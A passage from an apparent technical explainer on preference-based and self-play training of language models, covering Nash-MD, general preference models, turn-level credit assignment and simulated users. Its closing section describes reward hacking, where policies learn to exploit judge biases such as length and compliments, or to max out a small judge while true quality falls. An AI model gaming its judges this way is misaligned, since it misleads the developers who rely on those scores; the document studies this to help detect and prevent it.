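In the earlier example, the step from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 led away from the minimax winner. Suppose the same step also moves the log-probabilities a fifth of the way towards an anchor policy that gives all three equal probability. The result is 0.65, 0.18 and 0.17. The product of the probabilities rises from 0.018 to 0.020, so by this measure the policy now moves towards the minimax winner.

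Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, applies this pull to the opponent too. In each round it forms a mixture of the current and anchor policies, and then improves on that mixture:

m_k(τ) ∝ π_k(τ)^(1−ηβ) · μ(τ)^(ηβ)

π_{k+1}(τ) ∝ m_k(τ) · exp( η · P(τ, m_k) )

Here η is the step size, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and P(τ, m_k) is the win rate of τ against the mixture. Let d_k be the KL divergence between the equilibrium of the penalised game and the policy in round k. Munos and colleagues prove that

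d_{k+1} ≤ (1 − ηβ) · d_k + 2η²

The first term shrinks the distance in each round, and the second is the error from taking a finite step. When β = 0, the first term no longer shrinks the distance. If the step size decreases at the right rate, the distance after T rounds is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)).

Shani, Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for whole interactions. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), updates the model's choice at every turn using the expected final preference minus the KL penalties still to come. The opponent can be the current policy instead of the mixture. The last policy again converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, at a rate proportional to 1/T.

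For language models, this guarantee is mostly qualitative. The bound can grow with the cube of the number of turns, and it depends on the lowest probability the anchor policy gives to any possible output, which is tiny for a long message. The proof also assumes exact updates in every situation, but Shani and colleagues ran a version that used a neural network and left out the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one.

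Both theorems also describe a compromise with the anchor policy. Suppose the anchor plays A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With β = 0.5, the penalised game's equilibrium probabilities are about 0.64, 0.19 and 0.16, and a rival that always plays C would beat this policy 72% of the time. With β = 0.1, they are about 0.43, 0.23 and 0.34, and the same rival would win 60% of the time. A weaker penalty brings the policy closer to the minimax winner, but it also loosens the Nash-MD bound, here by a factor of 25 for the same number of rounds.

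### Preference models that can represent circles

Training can respond to a circle only if the judge's verdicts contain one. A judge that reads both responses together can produce circles, but it has to read every pair. General preference models, introduced in 2025, read each response only once and can still produce them.

Such a model represents each response as a set of arrows, one in each of k planes. If the arrows for responses i and j in a plane have coordinates (aᵢ, bᵢ) and (aⱼ, bⱼ), the score for i over j is

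s(i, j) = bᵢ · aⱼ − aᵢ · bⱼ

The formula makes the score antisymmetric (also called skew-symmetric). For arrows of length 1, the score is the sine of the angle between them. Three arrows 120 degrees apart therefore form a cycle in which each response beats the next with a score of 0.87, which the logistic function converts to a 70% chance of winning. With several planes, the model adds the scores from each plane, using weights that depend on the prompt.

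*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (GPRL; Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure in the update. GPRL samples eight responses per prompt and, in each plane, averages each response's score against the other seven. It divides these averages by their standard deviation within the plane, then adds them up using the model's weights to get an advantage for the usual clipped objective. Scaling each plane separately prevents a plane with large scores from dominating. It also means the update no longer follows the gradient of the win rate, so the convergence proofs for SPO and Nash-MD don't apply.

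Umer and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge:

| Training method | Preference model (8B) | Length-corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Bradley-Terry | 41.92% |
| SPPO | Bradley-Terry | 42.55% |
| SPPO | General | 39.45% |
| GPRL | General, three planes | 56.51% |

The improvement is large, but there is little reason to attribute it to representing circular preferences. SPPO did worse with the general model than with Bradley-Terry, so representing circles wasn't enough. GPRL with only one plane reached 44.21%, although one plane can represent a simple circle. Scaling all planes together instead of separately lowered the score by about 4 points, and removing a controller that rebalances the planes during training lowered it by 3.67. These results suggest that GPRL gains mainly from keeping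 several aspects of quality separate. Umer and colleagues also used only one preference dataset and, for their main comparison, one starting model.

In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) identify a weakness of general preference models. Suppose one response beats three others, which beat one another in a circle. In a single plane, every response it beats must lie in the half-circle behind its arrow, but three responses that beat one another in a circle can't all lie in the same half-circle. More planes help, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed number of planes, there is some circle for which the model can't represent a response that beats every member.

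Their solution adds an ordinary score r to the arrows:

s(i, j) = r(i) − r(j) + c(i, j)

where c is the circular part. A high enough r lets the excellent response win whatever the circular part contains. On RewardBench 2, the hybrid model's accuracy with a 2-billion-parameter base was 57.6%, compared with 56.4% for the best general model and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter base, the figures were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. The tie between the last two suggests that circles matter little on this benchmark, which mostly asks a judge to separate right answers from wrong ones.

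Huang and colleagues then trained language models with a version of SPPO that changes the preference measure over time. In round t, it multiplies the score difference by 1 + 1/√t and the circular part by 1 − 1/√t, so the model learns the general ranking first. The average policy provably approaches the equilibrium of the full game, but the experiments ran for only three rounds. The circular part had no weight in round 1 and 42% of its full weight in round 3. With the smaller preference model, this schedule raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 43.0% to 44.75%. Because circular preferences had so little weight in training, the gain is weak evidence about their value.

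### Several criteria at once

A single judge with several criteria can also produce circular preferences. If the three groups in the tutoring example were three criteria, a judge that preferred whichever session won on more criteria would produce the same circle. Keeping the criteria separate avoids this but creates a new difficulty for self-play.

Suppose A always beats B on clarity and B always beats A on brevity. The model plays A with probability p, its opponent plays A with probability q, and the model's result is its win rate on its worse criterion. If the opponent commits first, the model can copy it and get ½ on both. If the model commits first, its best choice is p = ½, but the opponent can then always play A, which leaves the model with a win rate of ¼ on clarity. If there were only one criterion, the model would get ½ whichever side committed first. The minimax theorem fails with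 two criteria, and so does the proof that a model can find the solution by playing itself.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, look for a policy that does as well as possible on its worst criterion against a strong opponent. (This is a different group from the one behind ArenaRL.) A KL penalty keeps the opponent close to the anchor policy μ, which gives its best reply a simple formula:

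π'(τ') ∝ μ(τ') · exp( −P(π, τ') / β )

where P(π, τ') is how often the current policy beats τ', and β now limits the opponent. Nobody has to train this opponent. The trainer samples responses from the anchor policy and gives more weight to the ones that the current policy struggles to beat. If the policy beats one response 80% of the time and another 40%, and β = 0.2, the second gets 88% of the weight.

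PROSPER finds the worst criterion for each prompt, measures win rates on that criterion against the weighted reference responses, and adjusts the policy's log-ratios to match. The reference responses come from a fixed model, which usually becomes too weak a comparison as training goes on. The weighting reduces this problem by concentrating on the references that still win.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts with individual checklists. They compared PROSPER with RLCF, an earlier method that combines the checklist scores into one number, and with two simpler versions of PROSPER:

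| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 42.4 | 25.3 |
| RLCF | 42.5 | 17.2 |
| PROSPER with one overall verdict | 44.2 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER with unweighted references | 47.6 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 37.6 |

Using separate criteria raised the score by 5 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, but didn't help on AlpacaEval. Weighting the references added 1.6 and 4.0 points on the two benchmarks. With unweighted references, the opponent never changes, so training can't go in circles. That version still did well, which suggests that circling wasn't the main obstacle in this setting.

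### How common are circles?

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's judgments were intransitive for 2.0% of response triples in the Nectar dataset. GPT-4o was more consistent than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

Eight responses form 56 triples, so if the 2% rate held, a group of eight would contain an average of 1.1 inconsistent triples. The rate may be higher when the responses come from one policy. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts were generally less consistent when the models it compared were closer in quality.

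Zhang and colleagues compared responses from a single model on 100 prompts. With enough responses per prompt, their judge often produced circles, even though they averaged over five verdicts and both reading orders. Asking about one checklist item at a time reduced the problem but didn't remove it. They also counted how often no response beat all the others. This matters more for training than how often circles occur, because a circle among weak responses doesn't change which response is best overall.

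In the summarisation results of Munos and colleagues, preferences among three of the 14 models ran in a circle. The RLHF model beat the self-play model in 51.1% of comparisons, the self-play model beat a third model in 51.2%, and the third beat the RLHF model in 51.0%. These margins are small enough to be due to chance. A version of Nash-MD beat all 13 other models, so the circle did not affect which model was best.

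Noise alone can produce such patterns. Suppose a judge has a perfectly consistent ranking of three responses but gets each comparison wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The chance of a circle is

e · (1 − e)² + e² · (1 − e) = e · (1 − e)

so an error rate of just over 2% would be enough to make 2% of triples circular. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* attributes the high rate it found for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo to bias, because that judge often couldn't tell which response was better. *ELSPR* (2025) likewise treats circles as errors and removes them from the data used to train judges.

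Collecting more verdicts on the same three responses can distinguish a stable circle from random noise. If the circle is only noise, at least one of the three majorities eventually reverses. A stable circle may still come from a consistent bias, such as a judge that rewards length in some comparisons and confidence in others. In that case, the minimax winner would spread its probability over responses that differ in real quality, and correcting the judge would help more than changing the training algorithm. If the circle comes from groups of people who want different things, there is no error to correct. The measurements above all use AI judges on single responses, so they don't show how often people disagree in this way about whole conversations.

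## How does one verdict on a whole interaction reach the right turns?

The judge's verdict applies to a complete interaction, but the update has to change individual messages. A tutoring session might contain ten teacher messages of 200 tokens each. A win-or-loss verdict on the session carries at most one bit of information, which the trainer has to use to raise or lower the probability of 2,000 tokens. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

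### Giving every turn the same share

The simplest approach is to treat all turns alike. The basic policy gradient multiplies the log-probability gradient of every output by the same advantage, while Swamy and colleagues divide a trajectory's reward equally among its steps.

Dividing the reward equally among the turns doesn't change which policy is best. If a rollout has H turns and a win rate of w, each turn receives w/H, and these shares add up to w. Each rollout's total reward therefore stays the same, and so does each policy's average.

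This argument depends on the trainer adding up the shares without a discount. Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward by a factor such as 0.9 for each step of delay. With that factor, a ten-turn session that wins 60% of its comparisons would have a total of 0.39, and a five-turn session that wins 50% would have 0.41, so training would favour the shorter, worse session.

Another common shortcut, crediting an action only with rewards that arrive from that point on, also causes trouble. This works when an action can't affect earlier rewards, but here the share for turn 1 depends on the final verdict, which later turns help to decide. If every session has ten turns, the shortcut would credit the last turn with only a tenth of the win rate. On average, the update for that turn would have the right direction but only a tenth of the size. Assigning the whole win rate as a reward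 at the end avoids both problems, provided there is no discount.

The main drawback of treating every turn equally is noise. Suppose each of the ten turns offers a good choice and a poor one, and the model picks between them at random. Each good choice adds 0.05 to the session's chance of winning a comparison, and each poor one subtracts 0.05. A session with seven good choices wins 70% of the time, and when it wins, training makes its three poor choices more likely along with the good ones.

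A single verdict pushes the model in the right direction on any one turn 55% of the time and in the wrong direction 45% of the time. The trainer needs about 400 sessions before the average push on that turn is two standard errors from zero. If a session has 20 equally important turns, the trainer needs about 1,600.

Comparing each session with more reference rollouts removes only some of the noise. If the trainer knew every session's exact win rate, 36 sessions would be enough instead of 400. The remaining noise comes from the other nine turns, and removing it requires a way to separate their effects.

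### A value function for preferences

Lang and colleagues separate these effects with a preference-based value function. Leaving out the KL penalty, the value of a conversation so far is the expected final preference:

V(hₜ) = E[ P(τ, τ') | hₜ ]

The current policy completes τ from the history hₜ, while the opponent's rollout τ' starts from the original input x. The advantage of a message is the expected final preference after the model sends it, minus the expected final preference before.

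In the router example, suppose the snapshot answers directly 80% of the time. It asks which router the user owns in the other 20%, and then makes good use of the reply only half the time. As before, a direct answer loses to a well-used question with probability 0.9 and beats an ignored reply with probability 0.8. Let a well-used question beat an ignored reply with probability 0.95. The win rates against the snapshot are then:

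| Rollout | Share of the snapshot's rollouts | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 80% | 0.490 |
| Asks and uses the reply | 10% | 0.865 |
| Asks and ignores the reply | 10% | 0.215 |

Before the assistant's first message, the value is 0.5. After the assistant asks its question, the value is the average of 0.865 and 0.215, or 0.54, so asking has an advantage of +0.04. Using the reply well then adds 0.325, and ignoring it subtracts 0.325.

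In a rollout where the assistant asks a question and then ignores the reply, equal treatment gives both messages an advantage of −0.285, which discourages the question as well as the mistake. The value function instead gives +0.04 to the question and −0.325 to the mistake, which add up to −0.285.

If the opponent also started from the current turn, as the forward-looking values of ordinary reinforcement learning might suggest, asking a question would get no credit. Two copies of the same policy would both continue from the question, so antisymmetry would make the expected preference exactly ½, however useful or useless the question was. The value would be ½ at every other point in every conversation too.

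An opponent that starts from the beginning will often answer directly, so the comparison shows whether the question was worth asking. Lang and colleagues write that the best policy should be preferred even to policies that never reach the current situation. They also prove that the difference between two policies' win rates against the same opponent is a sum of differences at individual turns. This lets the algorithm raise the overall win rate by improving one turn at a time.

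The true values are unknown, so Lang and colleagues train a second model to predict one value per turn. Training reduces the squared error between these predictions and estimates based on the final preferences. All the tokens in a message share one advantage.

To turn these predictions into advantages, they use Generalized Advantage Estimation, a standard method that combines the changes in value from the current turn onwards:

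Aₜ = δₜ + λ · δₜ₊₁ + λ² · δₜ₊₂ + …

Here δₜ is the change in predicted value from one of the model's turns to the next, except that the last δₜ is the change from the last predicted value to the measured preference. λ is set between 0 and 1. In the rollout with the ignored reply, the question's advantage is +0.04 if λ is 0, −0.25 if λ is 0.9 and −0.285 if λ is 1. A low λ gives precise credit if the value network is accurate, but passes on the network's errors if it isn't. Raising λ puts more weight on the final verdict and so keeps more of the verdict's noise.

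### The Education Dialogue experiment

Lang and colleagues tested the method in 2024 with the teacher and student described at the start, in an environment they called Education Dialogue. They had Gemini write conversations in which the student had a preferred way of learning, the teacher had a preferred way of teaching, and the teacher didn't know the student's preference in advance. They then fine-tuned models from T5, an older family of Google language models, to play the two roles. The teachers had 770 million or 3 billion parameters.

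They compared training on whole conversations with two kinds of single-turn feedback. Both kinds start from a partial conversation and two possible next messages from the teacher. In the first, a judge predicts which message will have the better effect on the conversation. In the second, the models continue the conversation to its end from each message, and the judge compares the two complete conversations. The trainer uses the verdict as a label for the two messages.

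For each kind of single-turn feedback, the researchers trained one teacher with a reward model and another with Nash-MD. The table shows how often the teachers trained on whole conversations beat them, with Flan-T5 XL, a small Google model, as the judge:

| Single-turn opponent | Whole conversations, reward model | Whole conversations, preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Messages judged directly, reward model | 60.1% | 64.6% |
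| Messages judged directly, Nash-MD | 67.2% | 75.8% |
| Conversations played out, reward model | 59.2% | 63.4% |
| Conversations played out, Nash-MD | 55.0% | 73.0% |

The last column uses MTPO with a mixture of the current and anchor policies. Each figure averages over three training runs per method.

Playing conversations out gives the judge all the evidence it needs, yet this feedback still did worse than training on whole conversations. Lang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The labels describe how the original teacher would have continued, so they become outdated as the teacher changes. The two versions also share an opening, so comparing them can't show whether a different opening would have been better. The value function avoids the second problem by starting the opponent from the beginning.

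Gemini Ultra's verdicts favoured the mixture variant over whole-conversation reward training at both sizes. They also favoured it over single-turn reward training at the smaller size, with an average preference of 0.723. At the larger size, the two published figures for the comparison with single-turn reward training, 0.951 and 0.069, contradict each other because they should add up to 1.

The clearest test of whole-conversation feedback keeps the reward-based method and changes only what the judge evaluates. Gemini Ultra judged the teacher trained on whole conversations better in only 54.8% of these comparisons at the smaller model size, but in 82.0% at the larger. Two models aren't enough to establish that the benefit grows with size.

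These models are very small by 2026 standards. Later researchers have used larger ones and looked for ways to assign credit without a second network.

### REFUEL: two continuations from a shared point

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, use a second continuation instead of a value network. Their method, REFUEL, runs a conversation between the current policy and a simulated user, then picks one turn at random. It samples a second message at that turn and continues the conversation from there to the end. The difference between the two final scores estimates how much better the first message was than the second.

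Returning to an earlier point is easy with a language model, because the trainer only has to feed it the partial conversation again. The model then learns from a squared loss:

loss = ( (1/η) · [ log( π_θ(y | h) / π_k(y | h) ) − log( π_θ(y' | h) / π_k(y' | h) ) ] − [ r(τ) − r(τ') ] )²

where h is the shared history, y and y' are the two messages, τ and τ' are the completed conversations, and η sets the step size. IPO uses a similar squared loss for single responses, but here the target includes everything that happens after the chosen turn.

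In the router example, suppose the two first messages are a question and a direct answer, and the win rates in the table serve as scores. If the assistant uses the reply to its question, the difference is 0.865 − 0.490 = 0.375. If it ignores the reply, the difference is 0.215 − 0.490 = −0.275. Either number alone is a poor estimate of the difference in expected win rate between asking and answering directly, but their average, 0.05, equals it. A squared loss trains the model towards that average.

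Gao and colleagues use a pointwise reward model to score whole conversations. If the judge can only compare, a trainer could keep the original objective by comparing both continuations with the same reference rollouts from the starting input and using the difference in win rates as the target. Comparing the two continuations with each other would bring back the limitation of a shared opening.

For their main test, Gao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with the original model's on 500 prompts. All the models in this table learned from the same type of regression and differed only in their data:

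| Source of earlier turns | Turn that training updates | Win rate at turn 1 | At turn 3 | At turn 5 | Average over five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored conversations | Last | 60.0% | 51.6% | 48.4% | 51.5% |
| Stored conversations | Any | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Model's own conversations | Last | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Model's own conversations (REFUEL) | Any | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |

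Models trained on stored conversations did well at first but lost most of their lead by the fifth turn. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the stored histories containing another model's messages, while a deployed model has to continue from its own. Training on the model's own conversations and training on more than the last turn both helped, and REFUEL combines them.

Gao and colleagues also report that their 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama on long dialogues. REFUEL had higher win rates on the fourth and fifth turns, at 57.2% and 58.6%, compared with 53.0% and 55.4% for the larger model. With 500 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points, so the lead is uncertain. Averaged over all five turns, the larger model had the higher win rate, 61.2% to 56.6%.

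### SP3O: verdicts on shorter stretches

Another way to make credit more precise is to ask for verdicts on less text. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, August 2026) cuts rollouts into segments and compares those. A judge that compares two ten-turn conversations whole gives one verdict. If the trainer cuts them into two-turn segments, the judge can give five verdicts from the same amount of text, each applying to only two turns per conversation.

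The method extends P3O, which uses a second response to the same prompt as its baseline. In each round, a snapshot of the current policy generates complete rollouts. The trainer cuts them into segments and pairs the segments at random, and the judge compares each pair. The trainer then scales the update for the first segment by the difference in quality that the verdicts imply, using the second segment as the reference. After several updates, the trainer takes a new snapshot.

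The two segments can start from different situations, unlike the rollouts in earlier methods. This works because Assmus and colleagues assume that preferences are a logistic function of hidden rewards, so the second segment only subtracts a baseline. A segment from an easy part of a task will still tend to be preferred to one from a hard part, which adds noise. The assumption also rules out circular preferences.

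A segment also ends before its consequences are known. The judge therefore has to consider what happened within it and estimate how well the current policy would do from its last step onwards. Assmus and colleagues prove that if these estimates are right and the snapshot equals the current policy, segments give the same gradient as full trajectories, up to a constant factor. When the estimates are wrong by at most ν, the error in measuring the policy's value is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

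( 1 / (1 − γ) ) · √( L · log(2/δ) / N ) + γ^(L−1) · ν

where L is the segment length, N is the total number of steps the judge reads, and γ is the discount factor. The first term grows with L because longer segments mean fewer verdicts. The second shrinks because the judge's guess about the future counts for less.

Suppose γ is 0.9, N is 10,000, δ is 0.05 and ν is 2. The bound is 2.19 for segments of one step, 1.12 for 23 steps and 1.92 for 100 steps. If the judge can read four times as much, the best length rises to about 31 steps.

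When Assmus and colleagues trained a simulated running robot, they also found that the best segment length increased with the judge's reading budget. In three robot tasks with the longest time limits, at least one segment length outperformed every method that compared full trajectories. These tests used 50 simulated verdicts per pair, far more than people could provide for every pair in a large training run.

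They also trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text, treating each sentence as a segment. With passages of up to 64 tokens, SP3O and P3O performed about equally well. With 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reduced toxicity faster, while P3O and online DPO slowed down. This task suits segments because a classifier can usually tell whether a sentence is toxic without seeing what follows. A clarifying question is harder to judge on its own, since its value depends on later turns.

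### ArenaFlow: credit for decisive steps

A judge that compares full transcripts can also name the steps that decided the outcome. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, September 2026) adds this to the seeded tournament from ArenaRL, which the same lead researcher developed earlier that year. After each match, the judge lists the winner's pivotal steps, such as a search that found a decisive fact or the correction of a faulty plan.

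Steps that the judge names in later rounds count for more, because they helped to beat stronger opponents. The weight of round m in a tournament with D rounds is proportional to exp(η · m/D), where η sets how steeply the weights rise. The trainer adds up the weights of the rounds in which the judge named a step, then divides by the highest total in that rollout. The result is a credit g between 0 and 1, and the step's advantage is

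A_step = A + max(A, 0) · g

where A is the rollout's advantage from its final rank.

With 16 rollouts, the tournament has four rounds and the champion's advantage is 1.63. If η is 1, the rounds have weights of 0.17, 0.21, 0.27 and 0.35. Suppose the judge names the champion's third step in all four rounds and its seventh step only in the final. The third step has a credit of 1 and an advantage of 3.25. The seventh has a credit of 0.35 and an advantage of 2.20. All other steps keep the advantage of 1.63.

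Rollouts with negative advantages get no adjustment, so the method doesn't identify the step that caused a loss. The bonus also depends on the judge's assessment of the step itself, so the update no longer follows the gradient of the win rate.

Zhang and colleagues checked the judge's choices against those of three human annotators on 200 comparisons. The F1 score, which penalises both missed steps and wrongly named ones, was 79.5 out of 100. With the extra feedback, a training step took 248 model calls, only slightly more than the 240 for ArenaRL.

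On the travel-planning benchmark, agents trained with ArenaFlow scored 55.4%, compared with 35.9% for ArenaRL. But ArenaFlow also has a memory of reusable strategies, which it adds to the agent's prompt. Tests without individual components help to separate the two:

| Method | Step credit | Strategy memory | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaRL | No | No | 35.9% |
| ArenaFlow without memory | Yes | No | 41.2% |
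| ArenaFlow without step credit | No | Yes | 48.6% |
| ArenaFlow | Yes | Yes | 55.4% |

Step credit added 5.3 points without the memory and 6.8 points with it, about a third of the total gain. The memory added more. The ArenaRL baseline may also be weak here, since ArenaRL reached 41.8% with groups of the same size in its original tests.

Zhang and colleagues also describe several alternatives. AgentPRM trains a model to score individual steps. Tree-GRPO branches rollouts from shared points and compares the branches, much as REFUEL does. GiGPO finds identical situations in different rollouts and compares the actions that followed. It suits software environments better than conversations, because agents often return to the same screen, while conversations rarely repeat exactly.

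### Does training on whole conversations beat single-turn training?

Training on conversations takes far more user replies than people could write, so researchers use simulated users. Single-turn training has the advantage that it can start from real conversations and needs no simulated replies. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether whole-conversation training is still better.

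The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter assistant on conversations of up to five user messages with simulated users. Two judge models scored each complete conversation, so the experiment tests whole-conversation feedback rather than comparison with reference rollouts. Three of the four simulated users were a general language model instructed to play a user. The fourth was the same model after fine-tuning on messages people had sent to chatbots. The single-turn alternative used the same judges, but the assistant wrote only the next response in a real conversation.

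Suh and colleagues then tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of real requests with a checklist for each response, and in conversations with another simulated user that none had met in training:

| Training | WildBench checklist items met | Score with the new simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 61.1 |
| Whole conversations, basic role-play | 53.6% | 73.0 |
| Whole conversations, role-play after a real first message | 56.6% | 74.7 |
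| Whole conversations, role-play with personas | 57.7% | 76.8 |
| Single turns from real conversations | 61.0% | 80.9 |
| Whole conversations, fine-tuned user | 61.5% | 82.8 |

Whole-conversation training did worse than single-turn training with all three role-playing users, and was consistently as good or better only with the fine-tuned user. The two best assistants were about equal on WildBench, where the single-turn assistant won 49.3% of direct comparisons. WildBench favours single-turn training because it tests one response to a fixed history, so it can't reward a useful question asked earlier. In conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user scored higher with all five simulated test users.

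The assistant improved further when Suh and colleagues increased the size of the fine-tuned user model from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters. It then met 64.8% of the checklist items, compared with 61.0% for the single-turn assistant. Using a larger role-playing model brought no significant gain.

In one study, 283 people each worked on a writing task with two assistants for at least five turns and chose the better response at each turn. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat the original in 58.1% of these choices. The one trained with basic role-play won 50.6%, so its training had no detectable benefit for real users, although its score with its own simulated user had risen from 68.5 to 88.5. The study didn't include the single-turn assistant, so it didn't test the main comparison with people.

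### Simulated users who are too helpful

Models that play the user tend to be clear and cooperative, and they almost never end a conversation on their own. This distorts credit assignment because a message's value depends on the reply it gets. If the simulated user always gives the router's model number at once, asking for it will look more useful than it is with real customers.

Phan, Huynh and colleagues measured this problem in *MIMESIS* (October 2026). They gave customer-service tasks to the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and changed only the user. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading commercial models played the user. Small models without special training made the tasks too hard instead, lowering the success rate by about 15 points.

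Phan and colleagues' own simulator, also called MIMESIS, has 9 billion parameters. They trained it on human conversations and on people's explanations of why they had sent their messages. They also trained it to show 13 behaviours they had found in real conversations, such as changing requirements partway through or failing to answer a clarifying question.

They trained one agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS, then tested both across eight environments with nine other simulated users. The agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54, compared with 26.10 for the one trained with GPT-5.5, and did better with all nine users.

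MIMESIS also writes down a private thought before each reply, which gives the trainer another source of turn-level credit. After a conversation, a coaching model reads the thought and the reply and writes a short note on how the agent's previous message could have been better. The trainer then checks how likely the agent would have been to write each token of that message if it had seen the note, and gives the token a weight of

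g = σ( β · [ log π(token | history, note) − log π(token | history) ] )

With β = 1, a token that the note makes twice as likely has a weight of 0.67, and one that it makes half as likely has a weight of 0.33. Alongside the usual update from the task reward, a term in the loss reinforces each token in proportion to its weight. The weights can therefore differ between parts of a single message, which a turn-level value can't do. The deployed agent never receives the notes or the private thoughts.

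Adding this feedback raised the average score from 29.54 to 31.09, and scores again rose for all nine users. The users were all language models, however, so Phan and colleagues' results don't yet show that the agents serve people better.

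## What happens when the model learns to exploit the judge or the user?

Training makes whatever wins comparisons more common, so the model can learn to exploit any consistent mistake in the judging. Comparing rollouts removes some of these mistakes. Suppose a judge's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and two tutoring sessions, A and B, deserve hidden scores of 2 and 1. The judge also adds undeserved points:

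| The judge's error | Added to A | Added to B | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| Overrates all chemistry lessons | 3 | 3 | 73% |
| Adds 0.5 per compliment; only B has compliments, four of them | 0 | 2 | 27% |
| Adds 0.5 per compliment; both have four | 2 | 2 | 73% |

A bonus that both sessions receive has no effect, because the difference between their scores stays at 1. The bonus for compliments reverses the verdict when one session has more compliments, and cancels out when both have the same number.

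A judge's bias affects training only if it concerns something that varies between rollouts from the same input, such as length, flattery or a confident tone. A bias about the topic or the user's first message has no effect, because all the rollouts share them. The same is true of pointwise scoring if the trainer subtracts the group's mean score. Order bias is a separate problem, and judging each pair in both orders corrects it.

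### Judges that favour their own writing

*Self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour text it wrote, cancels only in part. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a test in which eight models judged one another's answers to medical questions. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. All eight did this, including those whose answers were among the weakest.

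The effect isn't always this large. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured smaller Gemma models by 3.8 percentage points relative to other judges, and a Llama judge favoured smaller Llama models by 2.6. A Qwen judge rated its own family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did.

Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce a judge's preference for its own output and could increase it, according to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026). Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports tests of six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, and models preferred their own output to better work by people.

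Suppose a judge adds 0.5 to the hidden score of anything its own model family wrote. If the policy belongs to that family, its rollouts and the reference rollouts all get the bonus, so the bonus cancels out. But in a test against an equally good model from another family, the policy would win 62% of comparisons. This simple kind of self-preference therefore distorts measurements of progress more than it distorts training.

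The bonus may vary between rollouts, however. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) lists several possible explanations for the bias, including that models prefer familiar text or regard a particular style as good and also write in it. In either case, the most typical rollouts would get the largest bonus, and training would push the model further towards its usual style.

### How a refreshed snapshot lets the error grow

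Suppose every extra hundred words lowers a tutoring session's hidden score by 0.2 for people but raises it by 0.3 for the judge. A session 100 words longer than its reference then wins 57% of the judge's comparisons, though people would prefer it in 45%. Training makes longer sessions more likely, so the next snapshot produces longer references, and a session has to be longer still to have the same advantage over them.

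If the average session grows by 100 words per round, it will be 1,000 words longer after ten rounds. People would then prefer the longer session to one of the original sessions only 12% of the time. The average training score would still be one half, as in every round.

Testing against the original model wouldn't expose the problem if the same judge compared the sessions, because that judge would prefer the new ones 95% of the time. Developers need different judges, preferably people, to notice the decline.

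Refreshing the reference snapshot also keeps pushing the model towards longer sessions. After ten rounds, adding a hundred words to a session still raises its win rate against the current snapshot by 7 percentage points. Against the original model, it would add only about 1 point, because the judge already prefers nearly every new session. Using the original model as the reference would therefore slow the drift towards longer sessions, but it would also teach the model little more.

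A KL penalty limits the total drift, but it also holds back real improvements, because it can't tell which changes people would want.

### Policies that learn to fool a judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested how far a model can learn to exploit a judge's errors. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as a "gold-standard" judge to label training data for smaller judges. The smaller judges supplied the rewards for training three small language models, and the gold-standard judge then scored those models' responses.

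Most of the experiments used pointwise scores from 0 to 9. Some of the small judges wrote their reasoning before giving a score, while others gave only the score. Most policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score from those judges, but their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

With reasoning judges that had learned from the gold-standard judge's own reasoning, both scores rose. Simple agreement with the gold-standard judge couldn't have predicted this difference:

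| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold-standard judge (100 is perfect) | Trained models' final gold-standard scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with written criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold-standard judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High |

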